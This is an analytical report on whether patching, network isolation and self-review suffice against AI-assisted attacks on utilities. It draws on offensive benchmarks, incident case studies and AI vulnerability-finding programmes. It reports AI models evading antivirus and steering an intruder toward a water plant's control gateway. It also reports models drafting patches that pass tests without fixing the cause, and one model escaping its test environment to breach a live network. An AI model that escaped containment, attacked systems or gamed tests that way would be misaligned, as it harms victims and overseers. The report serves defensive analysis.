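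*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides an attack into two parts. For the break-in, it uses 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities in total, some already public, some previously unknown and some added by the researchers. For what happens afterwards, it uses eight company-like networks, built for the study, with 156 internal machines. Some of the networks have antivirus software, an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour, or honeypots, which are fake systems set up only to reveal an intruder.

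The researchers tested six AI systems with the same prompts and budgets. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best on both parts:

| Task | Given only an address | With detailed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Break into web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spread through internal networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

The most detailed hints named the type of flaw in each web page or the specific known vulnerabilities in the internal machines. They doubled the success rate against web applications, so finding the weak spot was a large part of the difficulty. Removing unnecessary services gives an attacker fewer places to look. An attacker can get similar information about an old flaw in a well-known product by identifying the product with a scanner and looking up its vulnerabilities in public databases.

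The defences also had some effect. The agents set off honeypots, left warning signs and often failed at attacks that needed several steps in a row. But they also changed their malicious code to get past protection software, and one found an unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. GPT-5.5 is older than the models that solved Zero Energy, so the success rates are probably out of date. It is not known whether the newer models are also harder to detect.

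The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a network that it describes as defended. Each model had its own attacking machine and no supporting software. Only Claude Mythos gained administrator control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model alone understates the danger, because a real attacker would add tools and a program to coordinate them. An updated edition revises some rankings after tests of newer models. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and urges it to spend more on them, but AISI similarly cautions that better supporting software could have improved the Zero Energy results.

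The best recent evidence on what human defenders add comes from two tests with human attackers. CISA's testers attacked two US infrastructure organisations and published the results in August 2026. One organisation received alerts but largely let the attack continue. The other stopped the first intrusion quickly, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. CISA then continued the second test on the assumption that an attacker had got in some other way. Its testers took control of the main login system at both organisations.

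In the second organisation, people who acted on an alert stopped the attack. None of the three measures provides staff to respond to alerts, although a self-review can reveal that nobody reads them. The later takeover also fits the Zero Energy result, since in both cases an attacker who began inside found enough weaknesses in how the network handled logins. Two organisations are too few to show how often a quick response succeeds, and an AI agent may leave defenders less time to respond.

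### What an earlier intruder leaves behind

Most tests begin with a clean network, but intruders may already have broken into a real organisation's network. RAND, an American research institute, came across this problem while studying whether AI lets beginners attack computers.

In an earlier RAND study, volunteers tried to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a system to find hidden text. They had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself. Using models available to the public in April 2026, it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers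 gave it simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program froze.

The researchers infer that beginners can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. This strengthens the case for patching, because anyone with an AI subscription may now try to exploit old flaws that once interested only a few skilled attackers. But the challenges had no defenders and contained flaws that players were meant to find, so they do not show how well beginners would do against a patched system.

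During the tests, one AI model also used progress that another had made earlier on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could build on earlier attacks in the same way against organisations that patch only some of their systems or do not fully clean up after an incident.

In the earlier example of the town water utility, suppose an intruder exploits the flaw in the remote-access device in April and creates an administrator account called "support2". The utility installs the patch in May. Its records show no overdue patch on the device, but the account is still there. In June a second attacker gets into an office computer with a stolen password. An AI agent lists every account on the network and finds that "support2" belongs to nobody and has a simple password. The second attacker gets administrator rights in minutes, without using the patched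 flaw.

RAND observed this behaviour once, in a laboratory, so the result doesn't show how often it will happen. It does show why a late patch protects less than an early one, even after everybody has installed it, and it supports CISA's requirement that agencies look for signs of intrusion when they patch the most dangerous flaws. A review of old accounts would find "support2", but it would miss a better-hidden back door.

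### Monterrey: the login held

The clearest real case at a utility happened in January 2026, when an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. The security company Gambit later recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to study the attack on the utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

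According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan much of the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse stolen data. Claude's main program was 17,000 lines long, and Claude kept correcting it when something failed. The techniques were all well known, but work that would normally take days or weeks took hours.

The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server that ran an industrial gateway, which collects data from the plant and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Claude identified the gateway as a possible route to the plant and recommended it as a target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and passwords linked to the utility, and tried them automatically. After two rounds of guessing failed, the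 attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere, as SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached any control system.

Monterrey is not clear evidence that isolation works, because the login is the only defence known to have held. A computer in the office network could open the gateway's web page, so the first barrier between the offices and the plant was a single password. There may have been further barriers behind it, but the attack never tested them. The result could have been different if the login page had contained an exploitable flaw, or if staff had reused a password the attacker had already stolen.

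The guesses included factory passwords, so their failure suggests that the utility's staff had taken the basic step of changing the one on the gateway. Checking for factory passwords takes minutes and was probably more useful here than any patch. If the utility had instead sent its readings to the offices through a one-way link, Claude would have found a database of tank levels but no way to send a command back.

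The case also shows that operators can no longer count on an intruder's ignorance of industrial equipment to protect an undocumented connection. A human intruder who came for billing records might never have noticed the gateway or understood what it was, but Claude identified it within hours of gaining access to the office network.

Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities also need such monitoring. Its evidence supports an emphasis on prevention just as well, since the attack failed at a preventive control. Monitoring would have mattered more if the password had been weak. Dragos also plays down some of the alarm about AI. It has not seen autonomous AI disrupt industrial systems in real attacks, and it found no new industrial techniques in this one.

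### FortiGate: giving up on harder targets

In February 2026 Amazon's security team reported a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which many organisations use to protect their networks and let staff connect from home. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking attacker seeking money broke into more than 600 of these devices in over 55 countries. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skills and used several commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools for them.

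The attacker got in through firewall management pages that anyone on the internet could open, protected only by weak passwords and without a second proof of identity. Installing every patch would not have kept this attacker out, because the attack did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Taking the management pages off the internet would have prevented the break-in, and a self-review that looked up the organisation's own addresses could have found the exposed pages.

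Patching did matter at the next stage. Once inside, the attacker tried to exploit known flaws in other systems, including backup servers, and mostly failed. According to the attacker's notes, the targets had installed the patch, had closed the connection the attack needed, or were not affected by the flaw. Amazon found that the attacker gave up on hardened targets and moved on to easier ones.

Of all the incidents, this one comes closest to testing whether the measures work, because the same attacker encountered both well-protected and poorly protected networks and recorded what happened. It supports the agencies' advice, but its value as a guide to future attacks is limited in three ways.

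First, the attacker lost little by leaving, because easier victims were plentiful. An organisation may be safe only because others are less careful, and that protection shrinks as the others improve. A state that wants to disrupt a particular power company will not switch to another because its passwords are weaker.

The attacker also lacked the skill to continue when the AI services' suggestions failed. In Zero Energy, nine months later, the models overcame obstacles by doing their own research. A beginner who got around such a model's safeguards might not need to move on.

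Finally, the comparison was not controlled. Organisations that patch their backup servers may also have stronger passwords or staff who respond to alarms, just as certified firms may be more careful than others. Amazon sells cloud and security services, so like Dragos it has a commercial interest in how customers respond to such reports. Both companies based their accounts on the attackers' own files, which are better evidence than a victim's recollection but cannot reveal attacks that left no files.

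Later incidents mostly fit the same pattern. Martin reports in his article on AI and defenders that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Artex, the hacking framework most common in the NCSC's recent cases, gives attackers no ability they could not have had before.

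AI attackers do not always rely on known weaknesses. Booz Allen reports that in July 2026 an AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even perfect patching would not have helped, because the flaws were not yet known. This single case cannot show how common such attacks will become.

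### What a direct test would require

A direct test would start with a copy of an ordinary organisation's network, including its overdue patches, forgotten connections and old accounts. An AI agent would attack it from outside several times, starting from scratch each time. The organisation's own staff would then have perhaps a month, with their usual budget, to install patches, check isolation and review their defences. After that, the same agent would attack the repaired network with the same limits on time and money.

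The staff should do the work themselves, because operators need to know what the measures achieve when people are short of time and overlook things. A network that specialists had repaired perfectly would show only what the measures could achieve in theory. To find out which measure helped most, researchers would have to test versions of the network with only one or two of the measures in place. They would also have to record how soon the agent set off an alarm, since a delay of two days may be enough for defenders to act.

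Building a realistic network would be a bigger obstacle than model fees, as it took AISI five months. Adding defenders makes testing harder still, because the result then depends on how good they are, as Sperisen and colleagues point out. The fees depend on how large an effect the test needs to detect. If the measures cut the agent's success rate from 90% to 50%, about 20 attacks on each version would usually be enough to show it. At $168 each, the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in Zero Energy, those 40 attacks would cost under $7,000. Detecting a smaller drop, from 90% to 80%, would take about 200 attacks on each version and cost around $67,000.

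Existing tests include parts of such an experiment. CyberBinGym compared results before and after adding memory defences to the programs that Codex had exploited, but it covered single programs and a different kind of protection. AISI used three models to attack one hardened network, so its test compared attackers rather than defences.

The NSA comes closest to claiming a direct test. Its *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (September 2026) recommends patching, listing every device on the network and requiring a second proof of identity, followed by longer-term work such as segmentation. The guide's summary states that the agency validated these measures against AI-generated attack plans and AI-discovered flaws, "proving their resilience", but gives no success rates and does not explain the method.

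An attack plan is also an easier test for defences than a live attacker. If a patch blocks the third step of an eight-step plan, the plan fails, but an agent in the network can try another route. The same guide warns that its measures do not cover every possible attack and that nobody should rely on them alone. The NSA may have privately tested the measures against a live attacker, but its published claim is too vague to show whether it did.

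AISI's next version of Zero Energy should provide part of the missing comparison. Thesis9 reports that it will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If the models succeed much less often from outside, the difference will give a first estimate of how much a sound outer boundary hinders them.

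## Attacks that remain possible after patching and isolation

Even a direct test of the three measures would show only how many attacks they stop. A town may care more about whether its water keeps running, and a government about whether the country can bear the losses until better defences are available.

### Three senses of "sufficient"

The measures could be sufficient in any of these senses:

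- **Stopping most attacks.** Most attempts fail, and a rare attack counts no more than a common one.
- **Preventing long outages.** Intruders may get in, but essential services never stop for longer than people can cope with.
- **Keeping losses tolerable for a limited time.** Some attacks do serious harm, but a country can bear the total for, say, two years.

Patching and isolation could stop most attacks and still not prevent long outages. Suppose 500 water utilities together face 10,000 attempted intrusions a year, and these measures stop 99.5% of them. Of the 50 that succeed, 48 cost $200,000 each and do not interrupt the water supply. The other two each cut off a town's water for a week and cost $20 million. Losses total about $50 million a year, which a country could probably bear for two years. The outages would be much harder to bear if they all came in the same week, because utilities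 could not borrow crews and water tankers from their neighbours.

The British finding that best practice could have prevented nearly all recent attacks supports the first sense, but it is weak evidence for the second because one of the few remaining attacks could cause the longest outage. In Braham, Minnesota, by contrast, attackers got into the control system, but a backup and a full water tower kept the town supplied.

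### An operator that has done everything

Suppose the town water utility has cleared its patching backlog and reviews itself honestly. It has also removed the last network links to its plant and verified the air gap. Its offices still need the internet for email, billing and dealing with suppliers.

| Route | Reaches the offices? | Reaches the plant? | Which measures limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
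| Zero-day | Yes | Only if somebody carries the malicious code in | Isolation; patches on the other machines |
| Stolen password or deceived employee | Yes | Only with help from somebody inside | Isolation; review of what each account can open |
| Compromised supplier | Yes | Yes, through an update or a vendor's laptop | Review of what each supplier can reach |
| Control protocol that accepts any command | No | Yes, once the attacker is inside | Isolation |
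| Intruder who arrived earlier | Yes | Yes, if malicious code is already there | Isolation; review, if it includes a search for intruders |
| Weak encryption | Yes | Possibly, through a forged update | Isolation, in part |

### Zero-days, passwords and suppliers

Zero-days are common enough to plan for. Attackers had used about 29% of the flaws on VulnCheck's 2025 list of exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day each flaw was published. Some of the most serious zero-days are in central management tools, which let an administrator control many devices at once. An intruder who controls such a tool does not need to break into the devices one by one. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs, a research group at the telecoms company Lumen, confirmed zero-day campaigns against four of these tools.

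AI probably makes the threat from zero-days worse. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged it highly likely that AI would help skilled attackers find and exploit them. It also judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. That second forecast now looks too cautious, since 18 months later two models took over AISI's hardened test network without human guidance. Software makers can use the same models to look for flaws, but a utility has no control over whether they find them before attackers do.

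Phishing and stolen passwords together start more than a quarter of breaches. In May 2021 criminals used a stolen password to enter the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The remote-access account did not require a second proof of identity. The criminals encrypted office computers and, as far as anyone has reported, never reached the pipeline's controls. But the company feared that they might, and shut the pipeline down for five days. If it had just verified that the controls were isolated, it might have kept pumping, provided it could also run without its office systems.

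AI can help attackers deceive employees by writing a convincing email in any language or imitating a manager's voice on the telephone. Patching, network isolation and self-review do not stop an employee from giving a caller a password.

Attacks through suppliers are rarer but can reach thousands of organisations at once. Prompt patching offers no protection when the update itself is malicious, as it was for SolarWinds' customers, and an air gap fails if staff carry the update across it. An attack on a supplier can also disrupt an operator without infecting it. In June 2024, a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which analyses blood tests for several London hospitals, forced them to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,700 procedures. Better patching at the hospitals would not have prevented this. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected AI to increase the threat to both infrastructure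 and its supply chains.

### Controllers that obey any command

Modbus, a protocol that dates from 1979 and is still widely used, lets one machine read a controller's measurements and change its settings. Its usual form has no passwords or signatures, so any device that can send a message to a controller can make it open a valve. Modbus is designed to work this way, so a utility with no patching backlog can still have dozens of controllers that accept unauthenticated commands.

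In January 2024 attackers sent Modbus commands to heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine. The controllers then reported false measurements, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for almost two days in freezing weather.

With AI, an attacker needs to know less about industrial equipment to do this, as the Monterrey intrusion showed. Isolation is therefore more important here than for any other route. If isolation fails, physical limits can still help. For example, a dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount of chlorine will be safe whatever command it receives.

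### Volt Typhoon

The Chinese state-backed group Volt Typhoon, Newman's main example of attackers who hold back, has been breaking into American infrastructure networks since mid-2021. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, describe the assessed purpose as preparing to disrupt vital services during a conflict over Taiwan. The usual sequence appears in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory from February 2024:

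1. The group studies the organisation, its network and its administrators.
2. It exploits a known flaw or a zero-day in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall.
3. It obtains an administrator's password, sometimes from the device itself, and logs in as that person.
4. It copies the database that holds every user's scrambled password, then works out the passwords on its own computers.
5. It looks for a way into the plant, and has tried factory passwords on industrial equipment.
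6. After that it does very little except come back for fresh passwords. It probably copied one victim's database from three servers over four years.

The intruders mostly use tools that are already part of Windows, and they delete selected log entries, so antivirus software has little to find. They had kept access to some networks for at least five years. In one confirmed case, they reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

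A late patch does not remove intruders who are already in the network. Even an honest self-review may miss them, because the accounts they stole belong to current employees and a check for old accounts won't flag them. To catch the intruders, somebody has to notice suspicious activity, such as an engineer's account copying the password database.

The best-documented victim of Volt Typhoon is the small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The intruders were in its network from February to November 2023, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025). They got in through a year-old firewall flaw, so prompt patching would have closed that route.

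Accounts differ on how well isolation worked at Littleton. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a short summary of a trade magazine's article, credits segmentation with keeping the intruders out of the control network. But Dragos, which helped remove the intruders, found them moving between machines close to that network. It also lists mixed office and plant traffic among the utility's earlier problems. Dragos sells the monitoring system the utility was installing at the time, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. Both accounts are consistent with the intruders gathering information about the plant without taking control of it.

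The campaign continued after the FBI disrupted the group's network of hijacked routers in early 2024. Kapko reports that the group has since relied more on short-lived chains of hijacked devices, which it can rebuild in under two minutes. A list of blocked addresses is therefore of little use. Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy organisations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who say the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities.

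Volt Typhoon gained many of its footholds in victims' networks before AI could have done the work for it. AI might now let the group keep more footholds with fewer people, or let a less patient group copy its method. No public report has tied Volt Typhoon to a long outage, so the losses so far look tolerable, but they could become intolerable in a single day if the group used many of its footholds at once.

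### Weaknesses in encryption

Utilities rely on encryption to keep messages secret and to check the digital signatures on updates. An ordinary patch repairs a mistake in one program, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, every program that uses it is weak too, and both ends of each connection have to switch to another method.

Two sets of AI findings became public within a week, and they are easy to confuse.

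**The published findings** concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of *post-quantum cryptography*, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic released them on 30 November 2026. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains that the main result is an attack for a quantum computer. If *n* is the size of each building block in the encryption and the number of blocks stays fixed, the attack's cost grows roughly as

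*n*<sup>*c* log *n*</sup>,

where *c* is a constant. That is much slower growth than experts had expected. However, the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, so the improvement does not carry over to them directly. Against these standards the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, which makes it much worse than attacks already known. The panel expects improvements to the attack but recommends continuing to adopt the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also remains confident in them.

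**The undisclosed findings** concern encryption in use today. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of it, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC confirmed that the discovery was valid and separate from the published research. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and that these weaknesses do not affect the new US standards.

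Neither the governments nor the companies have named the affected methods. Soghoian (2026) criticises this silence in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The NSA told operators of its most sensitive networks to remove several methods, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that it did not describe those methods as broken. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They spoke before the companies' statement, which does not describe a practical break either.

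For a water utility, weak encryption is probably a less urgent danger than a stolen password. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an NSA release warning that attackers are already recording encrypted traffic to read later. Old tank levels would be of little use to them, but a network plan could be useful for years. A weakness in digital signatures would be worse, because an attacker could forge a manufacturer's signature on a malicious update, and staff might carry it across the air gap themselves. Nobody has said publicly whether the undisclosed weaknesses affect signatures.

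The remedy, replacing the cryptography, takes years. A US order from June 2026 requires the most important systems to change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, and gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to change by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to change their own systems in the first half of 2027.

Office laptops may receive post-quantum methods in an automatic update. A controller built to last 20 years may be unable to run them, in which case the utility would have to replace it. Because these methods are fairly new, both the panel and the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* recommend systems that can switch methods again if one fails.

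### Why agencies add authentication, logging and recovery

The Five Eyes agencies expect some breaches to occur, so their advice also covers leaked passwords and intruders who have already got in. Besides patching, CISA urges operators facing Volt Typhoon to adopt login methods that resist phishing. A physical security key, for example, works only with the genuine login page and gives an employee no code to read out to a caller. CISA also recommends sending logs to a central system, so that a copy survives if an intruder deletes the records on one computer.

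Tested backups and manual operation can shorten an outage, although they don't keep attackers out. In December 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand.

Manual operation needs people. Suppose the town's utility has 12 pumping sites, and somebody must visit each one every six hours. If a visit takes an hour with travel, the work takes 48 staff hours a day, or 42 eight-hour shifts a week. Eight operators working five shifts each can cover 40. With overtime they might keep going for a few weeks, but probably not for the months that CISA asks operators to plan for.

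Planning for long disruptions is reasonable. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (November 2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years and calls for urgent investment in resilience. *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, makes a similar case about American networks facing Chinese attacks.

### Are these basic measures too?

One could argue that the remaining attacks show only that a list of basic defences should include more than patching, isolation and self-review, since the other measures needed are also familiar. The Five Eyes appeal lists strong authentication and rehearsed response plans alongside patching, the NSA's hygiene guide recommends a second proof of identity, and organisations have made backups for decades.

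The reply is partly right, so the answer depends on how much "basic" covers. But if the word covers every defence that experts already recommend, including round-the-clock monitoring and a ten-year move to new encryption, the claim that the basics are enough becomes almost impossible to disprove.

A more useful rule is to call a measure basic only if an operator could finish it within a few months with its present staff and budget. This would usually include security keys for every remote account, a central copy of the logs and a trial restoration of the backups. It would exclude paying somebody to read the logs at night and training enough people to run the plant by hand for months. A small utility could therefore complete every basic measure and still be unable to keep the water running through a long attack.

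## How long the measures must last before AI defences reach operators

Relying on basic measures for now makes sense only if better defences are on the way. Those defences may still take some time to reach operators. AI systems already find flaws faster than people can, but an operator is no safer until a fix is running on its own machines, and AI has done much less to speed up the steps between finding a flaw and installing the fix.

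### Six stages

Finding a flaw is only one stage in getting rid of it, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out. The full work of AI-based defensive tools has six stages:

1. Finding a possible flaw in a program or its settings.
2. Confirming that the flaw is real, that attackers could reach it and that nobody has reported it already.
3. Writing a fix that removes the cause and breaks nothing else.
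4. Releasing the fix. If other products contain the faulty program, their makers have to update and test those too.
5. Installing the fix on every affected machine.
6. Detecting and stopping intruders who get in anyway.

AI-based defence is *mature* for an operator when fixes reach its machines before attackers can exploit the flaws, the tools catch most of the intruders who still get in, and the operator can run these defences with the staff and money it has. The same tools could therefore be mature for an online shop many years before they are mature for a water plant.

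### From a contest to real software

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in open-source programs. The competing systems found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws, at roughly $152 per task, according to Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*.

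The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found in the contest, where a patch only had to pass the organisers' tests. In practice, software maintainers, who may be volunteers, must also accept a patch, and operators such as hospitals must install it.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic has tried the same work on software in daily use. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. The company then admitted about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and health care.

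Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes its progress on a dashboard. Claude first produces *candidates*, which are crashes or suspected flaws. Six outside security firms check some of them and report the real ones to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic sends other reports to maintainers without this check.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
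|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The November figures come from Anthropic (2026). Openwall (2026) preserved the May counts of reports and patches, and VulnCheck recorded the May count of candidates.

Over these five months, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers, like operators, face a growing queue. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough.

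Human confirmation of flaws is even further behind. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But by November the outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidate flaws Claude had found, and Anthropic calls this review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic also has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

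### Reading the ledger

A public ledger behind the dashboard lists individual findings. VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked fixed in November and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The low number of fixes made headlines, including *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked VulnCheck's figures and found that the dashboard's 629 patches and the ledger's 217 both come from Anthropic. The larger number counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The ledger may be slower to record fixes. In September it showed 202 and the dashboard 421, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By November the ledger had gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208. VulnCheck's *After 7-months,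 Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises Anthropic for only 15 new fixes in two months. That figure is correct for the ledger, but maintainers probably fixed more flaws than the ledger recorded.

VulnCheck also misreads the roughly 1,650 entries marked "duplicate" as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic waits. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. The 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for VulnCheck's worry.

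Most ledger entries reveal very little. Each starts as a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the details of the finding. Changing any word of those details would produce a different hash, so when Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match what it committed to earlier. But a hash does not show that the flaw is real, and the dates beside the entries come from Anthropic's own records. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust data they could not examine. The ledger addresses that complaint only gradually, as Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw for more entries.

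The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so it understates what Glasswing has achieved. The more serious omission for operators is that it doesn't show whether patches have been installed. Anthropic itself warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

The totals also don't show how dangerous the flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of two that attackers have exploited. The number may be low because patches came in time or because attackers had little use for the flaws.

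The outside firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, but this rate is weak evidence about reports that nobody has checked. It also includes real bugs that maintainers already knew about or do not intend to fix. Of 34 published reports that Anthropic's scanner produced for the data-transfer tool cURL, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Experts have examined cURL closely for years, so it may have fewer serious flaws left than most programs.

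Careful checking seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen's own small project verifies each finding and attaches evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source programs, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The projects and flaws differ too much for a fair comparison with Glasswing, but the result suggests that a few well-checked reports are more useful to a maintainer than many doubtful ones.

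### Writing fixes and catching intruders

AI can draft a patch in minutes, but the draft may be wrong. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests but did not fix the underlying cause.

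That failure also casts some doubt on contest results, since automated tests can pass a patch that an experienced engineer would reject. The six flaws were unusually hard, though, and both companies have since released stronger models. AI-drafted patches are probably good enough to save engineers time on many ordinary flaws, but not to be installed in a treatment plant unchecked.

Before the surge of 2026, slow patch writing seldom left users exposed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) notes that software makers had fixed 96.9% of the flaws reported by Google's Project Zero research team within the team's deadline. Many attacks succeeded long after fixes were released because users had not installed them.

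Detection has had fewer realistic tests. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, names detection and automated response as areas where AI could help defenders. Mayoral-Vilches cites contests in which AI agents defended their own machines while attacking their opponents'. Defenders patched successfully 54% of the time, while attackers broke in 28% of the time. But the defenders' success rate fell to 24% if the patched service also had to keep running, and to 15% if they had to keep every intruder out. By those stricter standards, they had no clear advantage over the attackers.

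A water utility has to meet the stricter standards, because a defence that stops the pumps causes the same harm as a successful attack. Mayoral-Vilches also tested an AI defender on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, where it contained attacks that completely took over the undefended machines. However, his company, Alias Robotics, develops this technology, and two robots are much simpler to defend than a utility's network.

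Detection tools may also spread more slowly than tools for checking code. Murphy and Stone explain that programmers use a fairly small number of languages, while each organisation's network is different, so a detection tool needs fitting to each customer. A model that watches all traffic also costs money for as long as it runs.

### Why better discovery first means more work

People still have to install most of the fixes that AI makes possible. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, shows how long that can take even when the repair is simple. Many website owners could upgrade quickly, but industrial control systems and firewalls also contained OpenSSL. Their makers needed weeks to rebuild and test their own software before customers could update, and products whose makers had gone out of business never got an update.

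In an invented example, an open-source library inside a plant's controller has a similar flaw, and the plant can install updates only during its yearly shutdown.

| | Without AI | With faster checking and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the flaw | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| The library's maintainers publish a fix | Day 150 | Day 5 |
| The controller's maker releases an update | Day 240 | Day 95 |
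| The plant installs it | Day 400 | Day 400 |
| Time between the public fix and installation | 250 days | 395 days |

AI produces the fix 145 days sooner, but the plant is no better protected before the shutdown, and attackers get 145 more days to study the published fix. The earlier fix helps the plant only if the update arrives in time for an earlier shutdown, or if staff use the warning to put a traffic filter in front of the controller. Publishing the fix early does less harm if attackers would have found the flaw on their own.

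Better discovery of vulnerabilities reduces risk almost at once where software updates itself. Most Firefox users, for example, received Mozilla's fixes in a routine browser update. Cloud providers patch their own machines, which Murphy and Stone consider far faster than patching by customers. Poorly defended organisations thus benefit from their suppliers' AI tools without buying any themselves.

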